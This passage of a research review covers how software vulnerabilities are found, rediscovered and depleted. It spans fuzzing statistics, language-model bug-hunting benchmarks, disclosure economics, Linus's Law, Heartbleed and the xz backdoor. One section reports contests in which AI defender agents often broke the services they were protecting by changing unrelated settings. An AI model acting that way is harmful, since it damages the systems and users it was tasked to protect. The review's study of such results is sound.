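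The 15% seems too low. If a hundredfold increase in searching yields five flaws, each doubling yields about 0.75 flaws, and Böhme and Falk appear to have left out the factor of five. The attacker's search also adds to the defender's, because fuzzers choose their inputs at random. An attacker with twice the defender's machines therefore triples the total searching and can expect to find about 1.2 new flaws. The table applies the same rule to attackers with other numbers of machines.

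| Attacker's machines, compared with the defender's | New flaws the attacker can expect to find | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% as many | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10% as many | 0.1 | 10% |
| The same number | 0.75 | 53% |
| Twice as many | 1.2 | 70% |
| 100 times as many | 5.0 | 99% |

Searching first helps the defender far more here than in Anderson's product. With a ten-thousandth of Brian's hours, Paddy had a 63% chance of success in Anderson's product but would have about a 0.01% chance here, because Brian would already have removed almost everything Paddy could find. Searching first can't keep out a much richer attacker, since finding the next five flaws would take 250 million machines. The money is usually better spent on fuzzing every program a little than on fuzzing one heavily.

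These figures extrapolate from a pattern that Böhme and Falk measured for vulnerabilities over increases of a few hundredfold at most. They also depend on the assumption that both sides use the same fuzzer. The security researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied to the paper that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, and that a better fuzzer can reduce it by orders of magnitude. An attacker with a different fuzzer may therefore easily find bugs that the defender's would almost never find.

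### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) also uses the comparison with ecology to estimate what remains undiscovered, based on the species, here paths through a program, that have turned up only once or twice. If f₁ paths have each turned up exactly once in n inputs, the chance that the next input reveals a new path is about f₁/n (the Good-Turing estimate). If f₂ paths have turned up exactly twice, about f₁²/(2f₂) paths remain undiscovered.

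Böhme used this method to estimate how many paths the fuzzer AFL could find in libjpeg-turbo, a program for reading images. After 12 hours, AFL had tested 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had been reached by only one input and 70 by exactly two. From these counts, the next input had about a 1 in 142,000 chance of revealing a new path, and the estimated total was about 6,370 paths. After a day, the chance had fallen to about 1 in 1.3 million and the estimated total to about 5,200. But after a week AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the total estimated after a day.

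None of the inputs crashed the program. The chance that the next input reveals a new kind of crash is at most the chance that it finds a new path, because a new kind of crash requires a new path. A defender can stop fuzzing when the chance of finding a new path is low enough.

Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that the limit can be much too high when testers count pieces of code, because one input may reach many new pieces at once. In their example, the hundredth input enters an unexplored part of a program and reaches about a thousand pieces of code for the first time, so the estimated chance of finding something new jumps from 4% to over 1,000%. The estimate is 3% if testers instead count the inputs that reached code no other input reached. On eight real programs, an estimator based on this idea cut the typical error to a fifth.

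The exact risk remains unknowable, because calculating it would require knowing which inputs trigger the undiscovered bugs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* concludes that when fuzzers learn from earlier inputs, as most popular ones do, testers can only bound the risk. The bound covers only bugs that the fuzzer being used can reach and recognise. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that an AI agent found on a line of code fuzzers had run more than five million times.

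### Language models looking for known flaws

Language models can find such flaws because they read the code and reason about what could go wrong. The security company AISLE had used its AI system to find hundreds of vulnerabilities in open source programs. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) took 95 of these and tested whether ten small, cheap models could find them again. The models received the right files but no description of the flaws, and scanned the files four times.

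The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws. Scanning four times instead of once added 12 to 20 finds per model, raising the average share of flaws found from about 36% to 53%. This is much less than the 83% that four scans would find if each had an independent 36% chance of finding each flaw.

One reason is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. When the models also had a short AI-written briefing on the code, all ten found 21 of the flaws and none found 11 others. Nine of those 11 were in programs written in C, where the evidence for a flaw is often scattered across many files. Repeated scans also agreed with each other more than differences in difficulty could explain.

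Mixing models helped more than repeating one. One scan by each of the four best models together found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four scans by luna. Twelve scans split among three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, about half the price of luna's four scans. With the briefing, the other nine models found 19 flaws that luna missed in all four scans, so an attacker also has reason to choose a different model from the defender's.

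AISLE sells this kind of system and built the test from flaws its own AI had already found. The test therefore leaves out flaws that AI systems generally miss, so it probably understates how many flaws they all miss.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, set a harder test, using six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. Three other models each had three attempts at each flaw, again with the right file in front of them. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, at a total cost of $61. Claude Opus succeeded once for $88, and Kimi K2 never did, for $3.50. (The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives, dated May 2025, appears to belong to the older Opus 4.)

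Claude succeeded only once, on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that GPT-5.5 found every time, so adding the second model gained nothing. That flaw is fairly easy to see, because the code copies data of a length the attacker controls into a fixed-size buffer. Three of the six flaws were missed by every model. One was in a Linux file of only 518 lines, but recognising it required understanding how code elsewhere would treat two settings that should have matched.

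The models seldom reported finding nothing. They submitted 53 candidate flaws, mostly plausible problems elsewhere in the right file, and tended to settle on one too early. In FFmpeg's video decoder, they suspected the code that allocates memory, but the real flaw was a counter that could reach a value reserved for another purpose. Different models can apparently pursue the same wrong leads as well as miss the same flaws.

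Three attempts are too few to detect rare successes. A model with a 20% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, and over that many runs even a 1% chance per run makes at least one success nearly certain.

### Finding the same flaw twice

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, tested repetition more directly. They had five versions and settings of Claude scan ten small JavaScript projects five times each, then compared the reports with those of a scanner that gives the same results every time, made by their employer, Snyk. Claude usually repeated the findings that matched the scanner's, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five scans. Of the 161 findings that did not match, 80 appeared in only one scan.

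A flaw reported in every scan is not necessarily real. In one project, every scan reported a flaw that would let outsiders send commands to a database, but the code only printed the commands and had no database. In another project, every scan reported a flaw of the same kind that was probably real and that Snyk's scanner had missed. The models could also miss flaws consistently. In all five scans of the largest project, one version of Claude missed every listed flaw that would let outsiders reach files they shouldn't.

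Two searchers using the same language model therefore seem to find more of the same flaws than independent searchers would, as Chauvin expected. A defender can benefit by scanning with the models that attackers are likely to use. But if a second scan with the same model finds nothing new, that is weak evidence of safety, because the scan will tend to miss the same flaws as the first.

### Programs without an answer key

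Nobody has a complete list of a real program's flaws. As Shi and colleagues point out, a model may therefore find a different share of the listed flaws than of all flaws, and it gets no credit for finding an unlisted one.

Shi and colleagues also tried a search without a list. They gave each of five models 12 hours on each of 11 programs, starting from inputs that a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours, and checked the reported bugs by hand. The models made 18 confirmed finds of 13 different bugs. All the duplicate finds were in two programs. In four others, only one model found any bugs, and in the remaining five, none did.

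Those 13 bugs are only a lower limit on the number present. The models found nothing in five programs, including PHP, whose maintainers patched several critical vulnerabilities over the next two months, though the test may not have reached the vulnerable code. Researchers can use the overlap between searchers' findings to help estimate how many bugs are left, but this method can't account for bugs that every searcher would miss.

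Models that do poorly on known flaws may still find new ones. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that AI agents were finding, confirming and fixing flaws in real software without human help even before the restricted models of 2026.

### Agents that attack and defend

Unlike the experiments so far, those in *Cybersecurity AI* include an opponent. The paper reports 23 contests in which two teams of AI agents received identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one agent to protect its own computer and another to break into the opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and each contest lasted 15 minutes.

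Defenders patched at least one flaw 54% of the time, while attackers broke in 28% of the time. But the defenders often disrupted the services they were protecting, sometimes by changing settings unrelated to any flaw. They patched a flaw and kept everything running only 24% of the time. They did both and also kept the attacker out only 15% of the time. Neither the 24% nor the 15% differs significantly from the attackers' 28%.

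This does not show that the two sides are equal. With so few contests, the true gap between the attackers' 28% and the defenders' 24% could plausibly be anything from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The result also depends on what counts as a successful defence. Attackers failed to break in 33 times out of 46, so defenders would have succeeded 72% of the time if they only had to keep attackers out. Under the strictest rule, however, 26 of those 33 count as failed defences because the defender either patched nothing or let a service go down.

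The conditions were unusual too. Defenders had full control of their computers, attackers started with only a network address, and 15 minutes was often too short for an attack with several stages. People sometimes had to step in when the agents got stuck. The researchers had no list of the computers' flaws, so they couldn't always tell whether an attack failed because the defence was good or because the attacker missed an easy way in.

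The attacking agents were instructed to attack. Real attackers can instead choose an easier target, wait for months or, as in the race model, give up, so the contests can't show what would deter them.

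## Records of whether flaws run out and whether two searchers find the same one

Historical records show roughly whether years of searching have made flaws scarcer in the software people use, and how often defenders find a flaw that an attacker is keeping secret. Laboratory tests can't show either. Depletion, the fall in the number of remaining flaws as people find and fix them, determines the exponent g, and with it whether openness favours attackers (g below 1) or defenders (g above 1). Rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw, determines how often a defender's fix removes a flaw that an attacker already has.

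A large supply need not make rediscovery rare, because, as Schneier argued, people can keep finding the same easy flaws.

### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to check whether flaws run out. Rescorla followed single releases of four operating systems, because each release starts with a fixed set of flaws that should shrink as people fix them. ICAT listed 111 flaws for Windows NT 4.0, 106 for Solaris 2.5.1, 51 for Red Hat Linux 7.0 and 39 for FreeBSD 4.0. None of the four showed a clear fall in the rate of discovery. Rescorla also grouped flaws in a wider range of programs by the year they first appeared. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a significant decline.

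Pooling all 1,391 flaws did produce a decline, but part of it was an artefact. The data ended in 2003, so a program released in 2000 could not have any five-year-old flaws on record. Even with this bias, Rescorla put the half-life of a flaw at about 2.5 years. (The two fitted curves imply 2.3 and 2.8 years, though the paper later uses three and a half.)

Rescorla then asked whether a well-meaning finder should report a flaw at all. A report leads to a patch, but attackers can use the flaw until owners install it. Call the cost of these attacks Cpub. If the finder keeps quiet, the flaw does no harm unless an attacker finds it too, which happens with probability p. Attackers would then exploit it secretly, at a cost of Cpriv, until somebody noticed and the public attacks followed anyway. Reporting therefore lowers the expected cost of attacks only if

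p(Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

Suppose public attacks would cost $1 million and secret ones $500,000. Reporting the flaw saves money only if an attacker has more than a two-thirds chance of finding it.

If flaws do not run out, p is close to zero and reporting is rarely worthwhile. Rescorla argues that even if attackers eventually find every flaw, a loss some years away matters less than a loss today. At a 3% annual discount rate and the pooled rate of discovery, secret attacks would have to add 12% to the total cost before reporting became worthwhile. Rescorla doubts that they would add even 10%, because attackers who use a flaw widely soon get noticed.

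The conclusion depends heavily on Cpub. Rescorla accepts that automatic updates would reduce it, and that a vendor might avoid some of it by fixing a flaw without announcing it. Chrome and Firefox now update automatically, so the case for reporting a browser flaw is much stronger than it was for a Windows NT flaw.

### Dating the flaws in OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, repeated the test on OpenBSD with better dates. The project keeps a complete history of its code, so they could trace each flaw to the release that introduced it. They separated the "foundational" flaws, already present in version 2.3 of May 1998, from those that programmers added later.

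Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the next seven and a half years to 28 in the second half. Half of the reported foundational flaws took more than 2.6 years to come to light. Ozment and Schechter give no half-life because exponential curves did not fit their data.

Only one of the seven reliability-growth models they tried fitted the data, and it is a version of the 1/t law. The discovery rate falls in proportion to 1/(t + c), where c can stand for searching that took place before the study. The fitted rate fell from 0.051 flaws a day to 0.024, which makes c about 6.7 years. If time is counted from the start of that earlier searching, in about 1991, g is 1 and openness helps both sides equally, but if it is counted from the start of the study in 1998, g had reached only about 0.5 by the end of the study. We can't tell from the records which starting point is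 right, because nobody recorded how much searching took place.

Ozment and Schechter also use the model to estimate that people had found about 68% of the foundational flaws. This figure is hard to interpret because, in a logarithmic model of this kind, the number of flaws found keeps growing as long as the search continues, so there is no total to take a percentage of.

An earlier forecast for OpenBSD was far too low. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment fitted two models to 39 flaws found in version 2.2 by May 2000. The models predicted that about 4 and 11 flaws remained, and the more optimistic one had an upper limit of 18. But Ozment and Schechter's data contain 60 foundational flaws found after version 2.7 was released in mid-2000. They used more databases and a slightly later starting version, so the numbers are not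 strictly comparable, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Ozment now tells readers to use the later analysis instead.

### Why the studies disagree

Dating errors in ICAT probably don't explain why Rescorla found so little depletion, because they tend to make flaws look younger than they are, which exaggerates depletion. The length of the records matters more. In OpenBSD, the decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year, so a three-year study would not have found a significant decline. Rescorla had about three years of data for FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0.

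Rescorla had nearly seven years of data for Windows NT and Solaris, so something else must explain their steady rates. More people may have searched them each year, which would keep discoveries level even as flaws became harder to find. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Searchers also need time to learn a program. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, call the period before a release's first disclosed flaw its "honeymoon".

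OpenBSD is also an unusually favourable case. Ozment and Schechter chose it because its developers had long put security first. They counted closely related flaws reported within a few days as one flaw, and each bundle of fixes from an outside supplier as one. They acknowledge that the bundling may exaggerate depletion.

Flaws in new code offset much of the decline. Between the first seven releases in the study and the last seven, reports of foundational flaws fell from 55 to 29, but reports of all flaws fell only from 73 to 60. An attacker who can use any flaw in the current version would have noticed little difference.

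In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, for a total of 263 flaws, and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. Half of the OpenBSD flaws lasted more than 477 days before a patch came out, and half of the Firefox flaws lasted more than 308 days. One in ten lasted longer than 7.3 years in OpenBSD and 4.2 years in Firefox.

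These lifetimes are uncertain because Shi and colleagues inferred a flaw's age from the lines of code that its patch changed. For more than half of the flaws, those lines came from different releases. One OpenBSD patch deleted a 64-line function in which 63 lines dated from 2017 and one came from a release about eight and a half years older. The flaw had therefore lasted either a few months at most or more than eight years. The medians above use the shorter lifetime in every such case.

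Shi and colleagues conclude that both programs become more secure with time, because later releases have fewer known flaws per line of code. Part of this drop would appear even if security had not improved, since people have had less time to find the flaws in recent releases. New code showed no steady improvement in either program.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Ozment also made an early estimate of how often flaws are rediscovered. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credit several people with reporting the same flaw, and Ozment used public reports and emails to check whether they had worked independently. Of the 182 flaws with a named reporter between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent finders.

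The yearly rate of rediscovery was probably higher than 7.7%, because a second finder could get credit only by reporting the flaw to Microsoft before it was patched, usually within three months. At a constant pace, 7.7% in three months would become 27% in a year, but the pace probably slows because the flaws that are easiest to find are rediscovered early.

Ablon and Bogart used data on about 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. The share was under 1% for the first 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure.

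A constant rate can't produce all of these figures. At 5.7% a year, the average flaw would last 17 years. Infowarrior's *Rand*, a mailing-list post that reprints the study's key findings, reports that a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years, which implies early losses of about 17% a year. One likely reason for the difference is that most flaws in a stockpile have already survived for a while. The ones that many people could find are gone, and the rest are harder to find.

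Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a much higher rate in the same year. They studied more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and concluded that someone else independently found about 15–20% of them within a year.

Much of the gap probably comes from who was searching. Herr and colleagues counted duplicates among people who report flaws, many of whom use similar tools on the same popular programs. The owners of a private collection have reason to keep the flaws they expect others to miss. Ablon and Bogart also counted a rediscovery only if it became public, so they would have missed one by a foreign government that kept quiet. Critics of government stockpiles worry most about such secret rediscovery, according to Lawfare. Ablon pointed out in slides for the Black Hat conference that the time interval also matters.

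RAND's figure fits the attacker-defender models better because it measures how often public searches expose a flaw that somebody is keeping secret. But RAND's collection was small and may have been unusual. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, the head of Exodus Intelligence, a company that sells zero-days, put the average life of a zero-day at closer to one year and the maximum at three.

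The table compares the estimates over five years, assuming constant rates. The last column applies Rescorla's inequality without discounting, on the assumption that attackers and defenders rediscover each other's finds equally often.

| Rediscovery per year | Chance of rediscovery within five years | Exploits left from a stockpile of ten | Cost of secret attacks, relative to public ones, above which reporting pays |
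|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 25% | 7.5 | 2.9 times |
| 15% | 56% | 4.4 | 0.8 times |
| 20% | 67% | 3.3 | 0.5 times |

The higher rates greatly strengthen the case for reporting flaws, but an attacker with a large stockpile is still likely to have a working exploit years later. Even at 20% a year, an attacker who starts with ten exploits has a 98% chance that at least one still works after five years, compared with 33% for an attacker who starts with one.

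### The surge of 2026

Lbath and colleagues, from the US standards agency NIST and two universities, compared a decade of vulnerability records in November 2026. They counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. This increase remained when they compared records from the same issuing organisations and for the same types of flaw.

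Old flaws are the best evidence of whether flaws run out, because earlier searchers have had the most time to find them. In the code that Lbath and colleagues could date, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent between July and October as in 2025. Most of this increase reflected the general rise in records, and the share of old flaws among dated records grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Dates were available for most Linux kernel records but only 2–3% of the others.

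Lbath and colleagues find no sign that flaws are running out in the code they could date. This is weak evidence that the supply is endless, because a much stronger search would keep reports high for years even if the number of flaws were finite. Suppose a program has 10,000 equally hard flaws and people find about 490 a year. If searching becomes ten times as productive, they will find about 3,900 in the first year and 2,400 in the second. Reports will stay above the old level for five years, by which time 92% of the flaws will be gone if those found are fixed.

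The search for flaws became much larger. CVE records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people with no earlier credit. The number of records that name a finder grew by a factor of 2.1, so the number per finder fell by about a fifth. That could be an early sign that flaws are running out, but beginners may also find fewer flaws. Only 2,290 records, less than 3% of the total, name an AI system as the finder, but most records don't name any tool, so it is unclear how much of the surge is due to AI.

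Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has searched all the existing code. Mozilla similarly believes that defenders can now find all of Firefox's flaws. Others, including Gaynor, reply that fixing flaws one by one will never exhaust them. Lbath and colleagues sketch a scenario in which records that credit AI peak and then halve every 10 to 24 months, based partly on what happened after fuzzing and code audits were introduced.

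Firefox's numbers so far fit either view. Pesoli and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Claude Mythos Preview later found 271, of which Mozilla rated 180 as high severity. The stronger model evidently found many flaws that the earlier search had missed, although the two searches may have differed greatly in size. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. At the average rate in Shi and colleagues' data, about 15 a month, that would have taken more than two years, though the two counts may define a flaw differently.

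Such a burst could mean that Mozilla is clearing a finite backlog or that better tools keep exposing new sets of flaws. A better test would be whether each new model finds fewer severe flaws in code that has not changed since the last search. Even if each one does, new code could keep the total high, as it did in OpenBSD.

### Whether AI makes rediscovery common

AI could make rediscovery more common even if flaws remain plentiful, since laboratory tests suggest that people using the same model tend to find the same flaws. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, argues that language models now find "more or less the same bugs for everyone". Valsorda thinks this makes confidential reports less valuable, because maintainers can run the models themselves and keeping a flaw quiet protects users less when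 attackers can run them too.

Linux's maintainers similarly ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. The PHP flaw of October 2026 shows why, since three parties reported it within six weeks.

One flaw isn't enough to establish a rate of rediscovery, and neither Valsorda nor Lbath and colleagues give one. Duplicates would also become more common because more people are searching. Even without shared tools, if the rate of rediscovery grows in proportion to the number of finders, the 2.6-fold increase in finders in 2026 would raise RAND's 5.7% a year to about 14%, and an estimate of 20% to about 44%. At 14% a year, a stockpile of ten exploits would shrink to fewer than five in five years.

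## Tests of the claim that many readers make open source code safer

Supporters of open source software have long argued that publishing code makes it safer, because more people can check it. Their slogan, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997), an essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system. Raymond called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

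### What would count against it

Raymond's longer version of Linus's Law says that if a program has enough beta testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. This covers bugs of every kind, and beta testers can help without reading code. Other people turned it into a claim about security. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka "Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow"* quotes a white paper, commissioned by the Linux company Red Hat, that credits the security of open source software directly to its openness.

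Raymond's main evidence for Linus's law was that Linux worked. He argued that if the law were false, a system that complex, with that many people changing it, should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. But a system can run for months without crashing and still have hundreds of vulnerabilities, so the stability of Linux is weak evidence of its security.

The word "enough" also makes the law hard to refute. Whenever a flaw survives for years, the law's supporters can reply that too few people were looking. Testing the law requires specifying what changes as readers are added. There could be at least three effects: people find more flaws, find them sooner, or leave fewer in the code. The first two are nearly certain if nothing else changes, since extra searching can hardly reduce what people find. The third can easily fail, because somebody has to fix the flaws, and in an open source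 project the new readers may also write code with flaws of its own. Even if all three hold, attackers can read the code too, which is why openness helps both sides equally in Anderson's theorem.

### Files with many authors

In *Release Early, Release Often*, the chapter of the essay where he states the law, Raymond argues that extra debuggers cause little trouble because they hardly need to coordinate with each other. Programmers do need to coordinate, and Fred Brooks had warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding them to a late project makes it later.

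*Secure open source collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) used the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to study whether having too many developers can make a project less secure. *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (Meneely's 2011 dissertation) added PHP and Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic. For each kernel file, Meneely counted the developers who had changed it in the 16 months before a release. He classed a file as vulnerable if maintainers later had to patch a vulnerability in it, as they did for 284 of the 10,454 files.

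On average, 5.0 developers had changed each vulnerable kernel file, compared with 2.2 for the other files. Among files with nine or more developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with about 2.5% of the rest. (The dissertation gives 2.9% for the rest, but that is more than the 2.7% for all files.) Few files had that many developers, and they accounted for less than a tenth of the vulnerable ones. PHP and Wireshark showed the same pattern, and Williams (2020) reports in slides that files with six or more developers were four times as likely to have a vulnerability.

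Coordination also seemed to matter. Vulnerable files were more likely to have been changed by otherwise separate groups of developers, and by developers who were working on many other files.

The comparisons above don't show that a file becomes less safe when a tenth developer works on it, because they don't adjust for the file's length. A longer file has more room for flaws, and more people have a reason to change it. *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely and Williams, 2008), an earlier version of the kernel study, controlled for the number of lines.

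Frequent changes could also explain the result. Vulnerable kernel files had changed an average of 14.2 times, against 4.0 for the others, so the two groups differed more in changes than in authors. If every change carries the same small risk, files with many authors will have more vulnerabilities even if the number of authors makes no difference. Qu (2026) gives a similar explanation for Intel's large share of kernel bugs. Intel made 8.4% of the changes and was responsible for about 11% of the bugs.

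Differences in attention could produce the pattern even if every file were equally safe, because a file counts as vulnerable only once somebody has found a flaw in it. Suppose one file in ten has a flaw, among popular and obscure files alike, and people find three quarters of the flaws in popular files but only one quarter in obscure ones. Then 7.5% of the popular files would be recorded as vulnerable, compared with 2.5% of the obscure ones. The correlation would support Raymond, because more readers would be finding more flaws.

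Meneely also counted people who wrote code, while Raymond's argument is mainly about people who test and check it. Counting code reviewers is a closer test of that argument. In Chromium, the open source project behind Chrome, files that more developers had reviewed were also more likely to have vulnerabilities, even after allowing for file size. This may be because projects assign more reviewers to risky code. But files were less likely to have vulnerabilities if their reviewers had helped review earlier security fixes, so who reviews the code may matter more than how many people review it.

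The counts are still useful for deciding where to look for vulnerabilities. Meneely combined four measures of developer activity into a model that flagged 5.3% of the kernel files, and these included 31.6% of the vulnerable ones.

### Open and closed products compared

Most early studies of open source security covered only one program or a handful. In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, Schryen (2011) compared 17 widely used open and closed source products, including operating systems, databases, browsers, email programs and office software. He looked at how often people disclosed vulnerabilities in each product, how severe these were, and whether the vendor had patched them. He found no consistent advantage for either kind of software. The quality of patching depended on the policy of the company or community behind the product, not on whether its code was public.

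This is evidence against a large effect in either direction, but a sample of 17 could easily miss a moderate one. The products also differ in ways other than openness. Anderson suggests, for example, that Linux users may report a problem where Windows users would just restart the computer. Disclosure rates depend on how many people are looking for flaws.

Schryen also thought that OpenBSD's record seemed to refute Raymond, because half of its reported foundational flaws had lasted at least 2.6 years. Flaws can therefore stay hidden for a long time even in a project known for careful auditing. But publishing the code may still have helped, since the same flaws might have lasted ten years in a closed system.

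### How many reviewers it takes

An experiment can avoid these problems by giving every reader the same code. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, three of which the researchers had planted.

None of the 30 reviewers found all seven flaws, and the average reviewer found 2.3. The easiest flaw was found by 22 reviewers, and the others by 11, 11, 9, 6, 6 and 5. More experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

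The average reviewer had a one-in-three chance of finding any given flaw. If that were true of every flaw, and reviewers worked independently, each flaw would escape n reviewers with probability (2/3)ⁿ. Thirteen reviewers would then have a 96% chance of finding all seven between them. The real flaws differed in difficulty, which makes the task harder:

| Independent reviewers | Chance of finding all seven flaws, if all were equally hard | Chance at each flaw's measured rate |
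|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 88% | 64% |
| 13 | 96% | 80% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 95% |

Most of the extra reviewers are needed to find the three hardest flaws. If only one reviewer in a hundred would notice a flaw, it takes about 300 reviewers to have a 95% chance of finding it. With 30 people, the experiment could hardly have measured how often reviewers notice such a flaw.

Real reviewers aren't independent either, because people who learned from the same courses and colleagues tend to overlook the same things. Suppose nobody in half of programming communities knows to look for the hardest flaw, while a third of reviewers in the other half find it. The overall rate is still one in six. Twenty reviewers drawn at random from all communities would miss the flaw about 3% of the time, but twenty from one randomly chosen community would miss it half the time. Recruiting new kinds of reviewers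 can therefore help more than recruiting more of the same kind. Maillart and colleagues also stress the value of newcomers, based on data from bug bounties.

Edmundson's reviewers were at least paid to read the whole application. Volunteers choose what to read, and they may all choose the interesting parts.

### Heartbleed and xz

Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that went unnoticed for two years, was in a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length matched the actual message, so an attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords or encryption keys.

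The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL affected about 18% of websites with encrypted connections, according to Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*. The post distinguishes people who use a program from people who read its code. It adds that reviewing somebody else's code is harder than writing your own, and that few programmers know enough about security to do it well. OpenSSL had an enormous number of users, but very few people read its code. Free-riding probably contributed, since every company that relied on the library could hope that another had checked it.

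Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* reports that Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, said of some security flaws in open source code that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". After Heartbleed, the foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support important open source projects.

Zemlin's explanation is plausible, because two researchers found Heartbleed independently within days of each other. The bug was easy to find once the right people looked. Publishing OpenSSL's code had made it possible for them to look, but the bug still went undetected for two years. Vulnerability counts also don't reflect how much damage such a lapse can do, because Heartbleed is one entry in the CVE catalogue, just like a flaw in a program with a hundred users.

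For years, a single volunteer maintained xz, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan eventually became a co-maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version with a deliberate backdoor. Anyone with the right secret key could have used it to run commands on many Linux servers through their remote login program.

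Even careful readers of xz's public code could have missed the backdoor. Jia Tan disguised the malicious code as test data and kept the script that activated it out of the public repository, adding it only to the release packages.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later, after noticing that remote logins were taking half a second longer than they should. Freund hadn't been reviewing xz, but because the software was open, he could trace the delay to it, work out what had happened and warn everyone before the backdoor reached most stable versions of Linux.

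Openness thus gave the attacker a way in, then helped an outsider catch the attack. Attackers can get into closed software too. In 2020, intruders put a backdoor into updates for a closed network management product from SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and about nine months passed before anyone discovered the backdoor. Two cases are too few to show which kind of software is easier to infiltrate, but the xz case shows why more contributors don't always make software safer. Each person trusted to publish releases can catch other people's mistakes, but can also attack the users without anyone else's help.

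### When AI can read all public code

AI has largely ended the shortage of readers that allowed Heartbleed to last so long. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in about six months of 2025, Google's AI agent CodeMender supplied 72 security fixes to open source projects, the largest of which had 4.5 million lines of code. More people are looking too. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of CVE credits going to first-time finders fell every year from 2022 to 2025, then jumped from 51% to 70% in 2026.

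The new searches suggest that human readers had missed many flaws. The jump in reports of severe flaws at least ten years old affected the Linux kernel and open source packages as well as Windows. Anyone could have read the open source code in that time. Outside the kernel, too few flaws have known ages to show whether open or closed software had kept more of its old flaws.

Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have benefited most from AI so far, because they had access to their code all along. Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many CVE records for their own software in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025, while third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programs, issued 1.6 times as many. This reversed the trend since 2022, when third-party records began growing faster.

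The inference is reasonable, but the figures don't compare open with closed software, because the first group includes open source projects that issue their own records, such as the Linux kernel. The figures also don't show who found the flaws. If an outsider reports a flaw in Chrome, Google may issue the record, so some of the growth in owners' records may come from outsiders with AI tools.

Vendors of closed programs can now scan their private code with the same AI models that outsiders use on public code, so open source has lost part of whatever advantage it had in the number of readers. It can still attract readers the owner would not have chosen, who may notice things the owner's staff and tools would miss, as Freund did. That advantage will shrink if everyone relies on a few similar models. In laboratory tests, repeated scans by one model tended to miss the same flaws, so adding more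 scans helps far less than adding independent reviewers.

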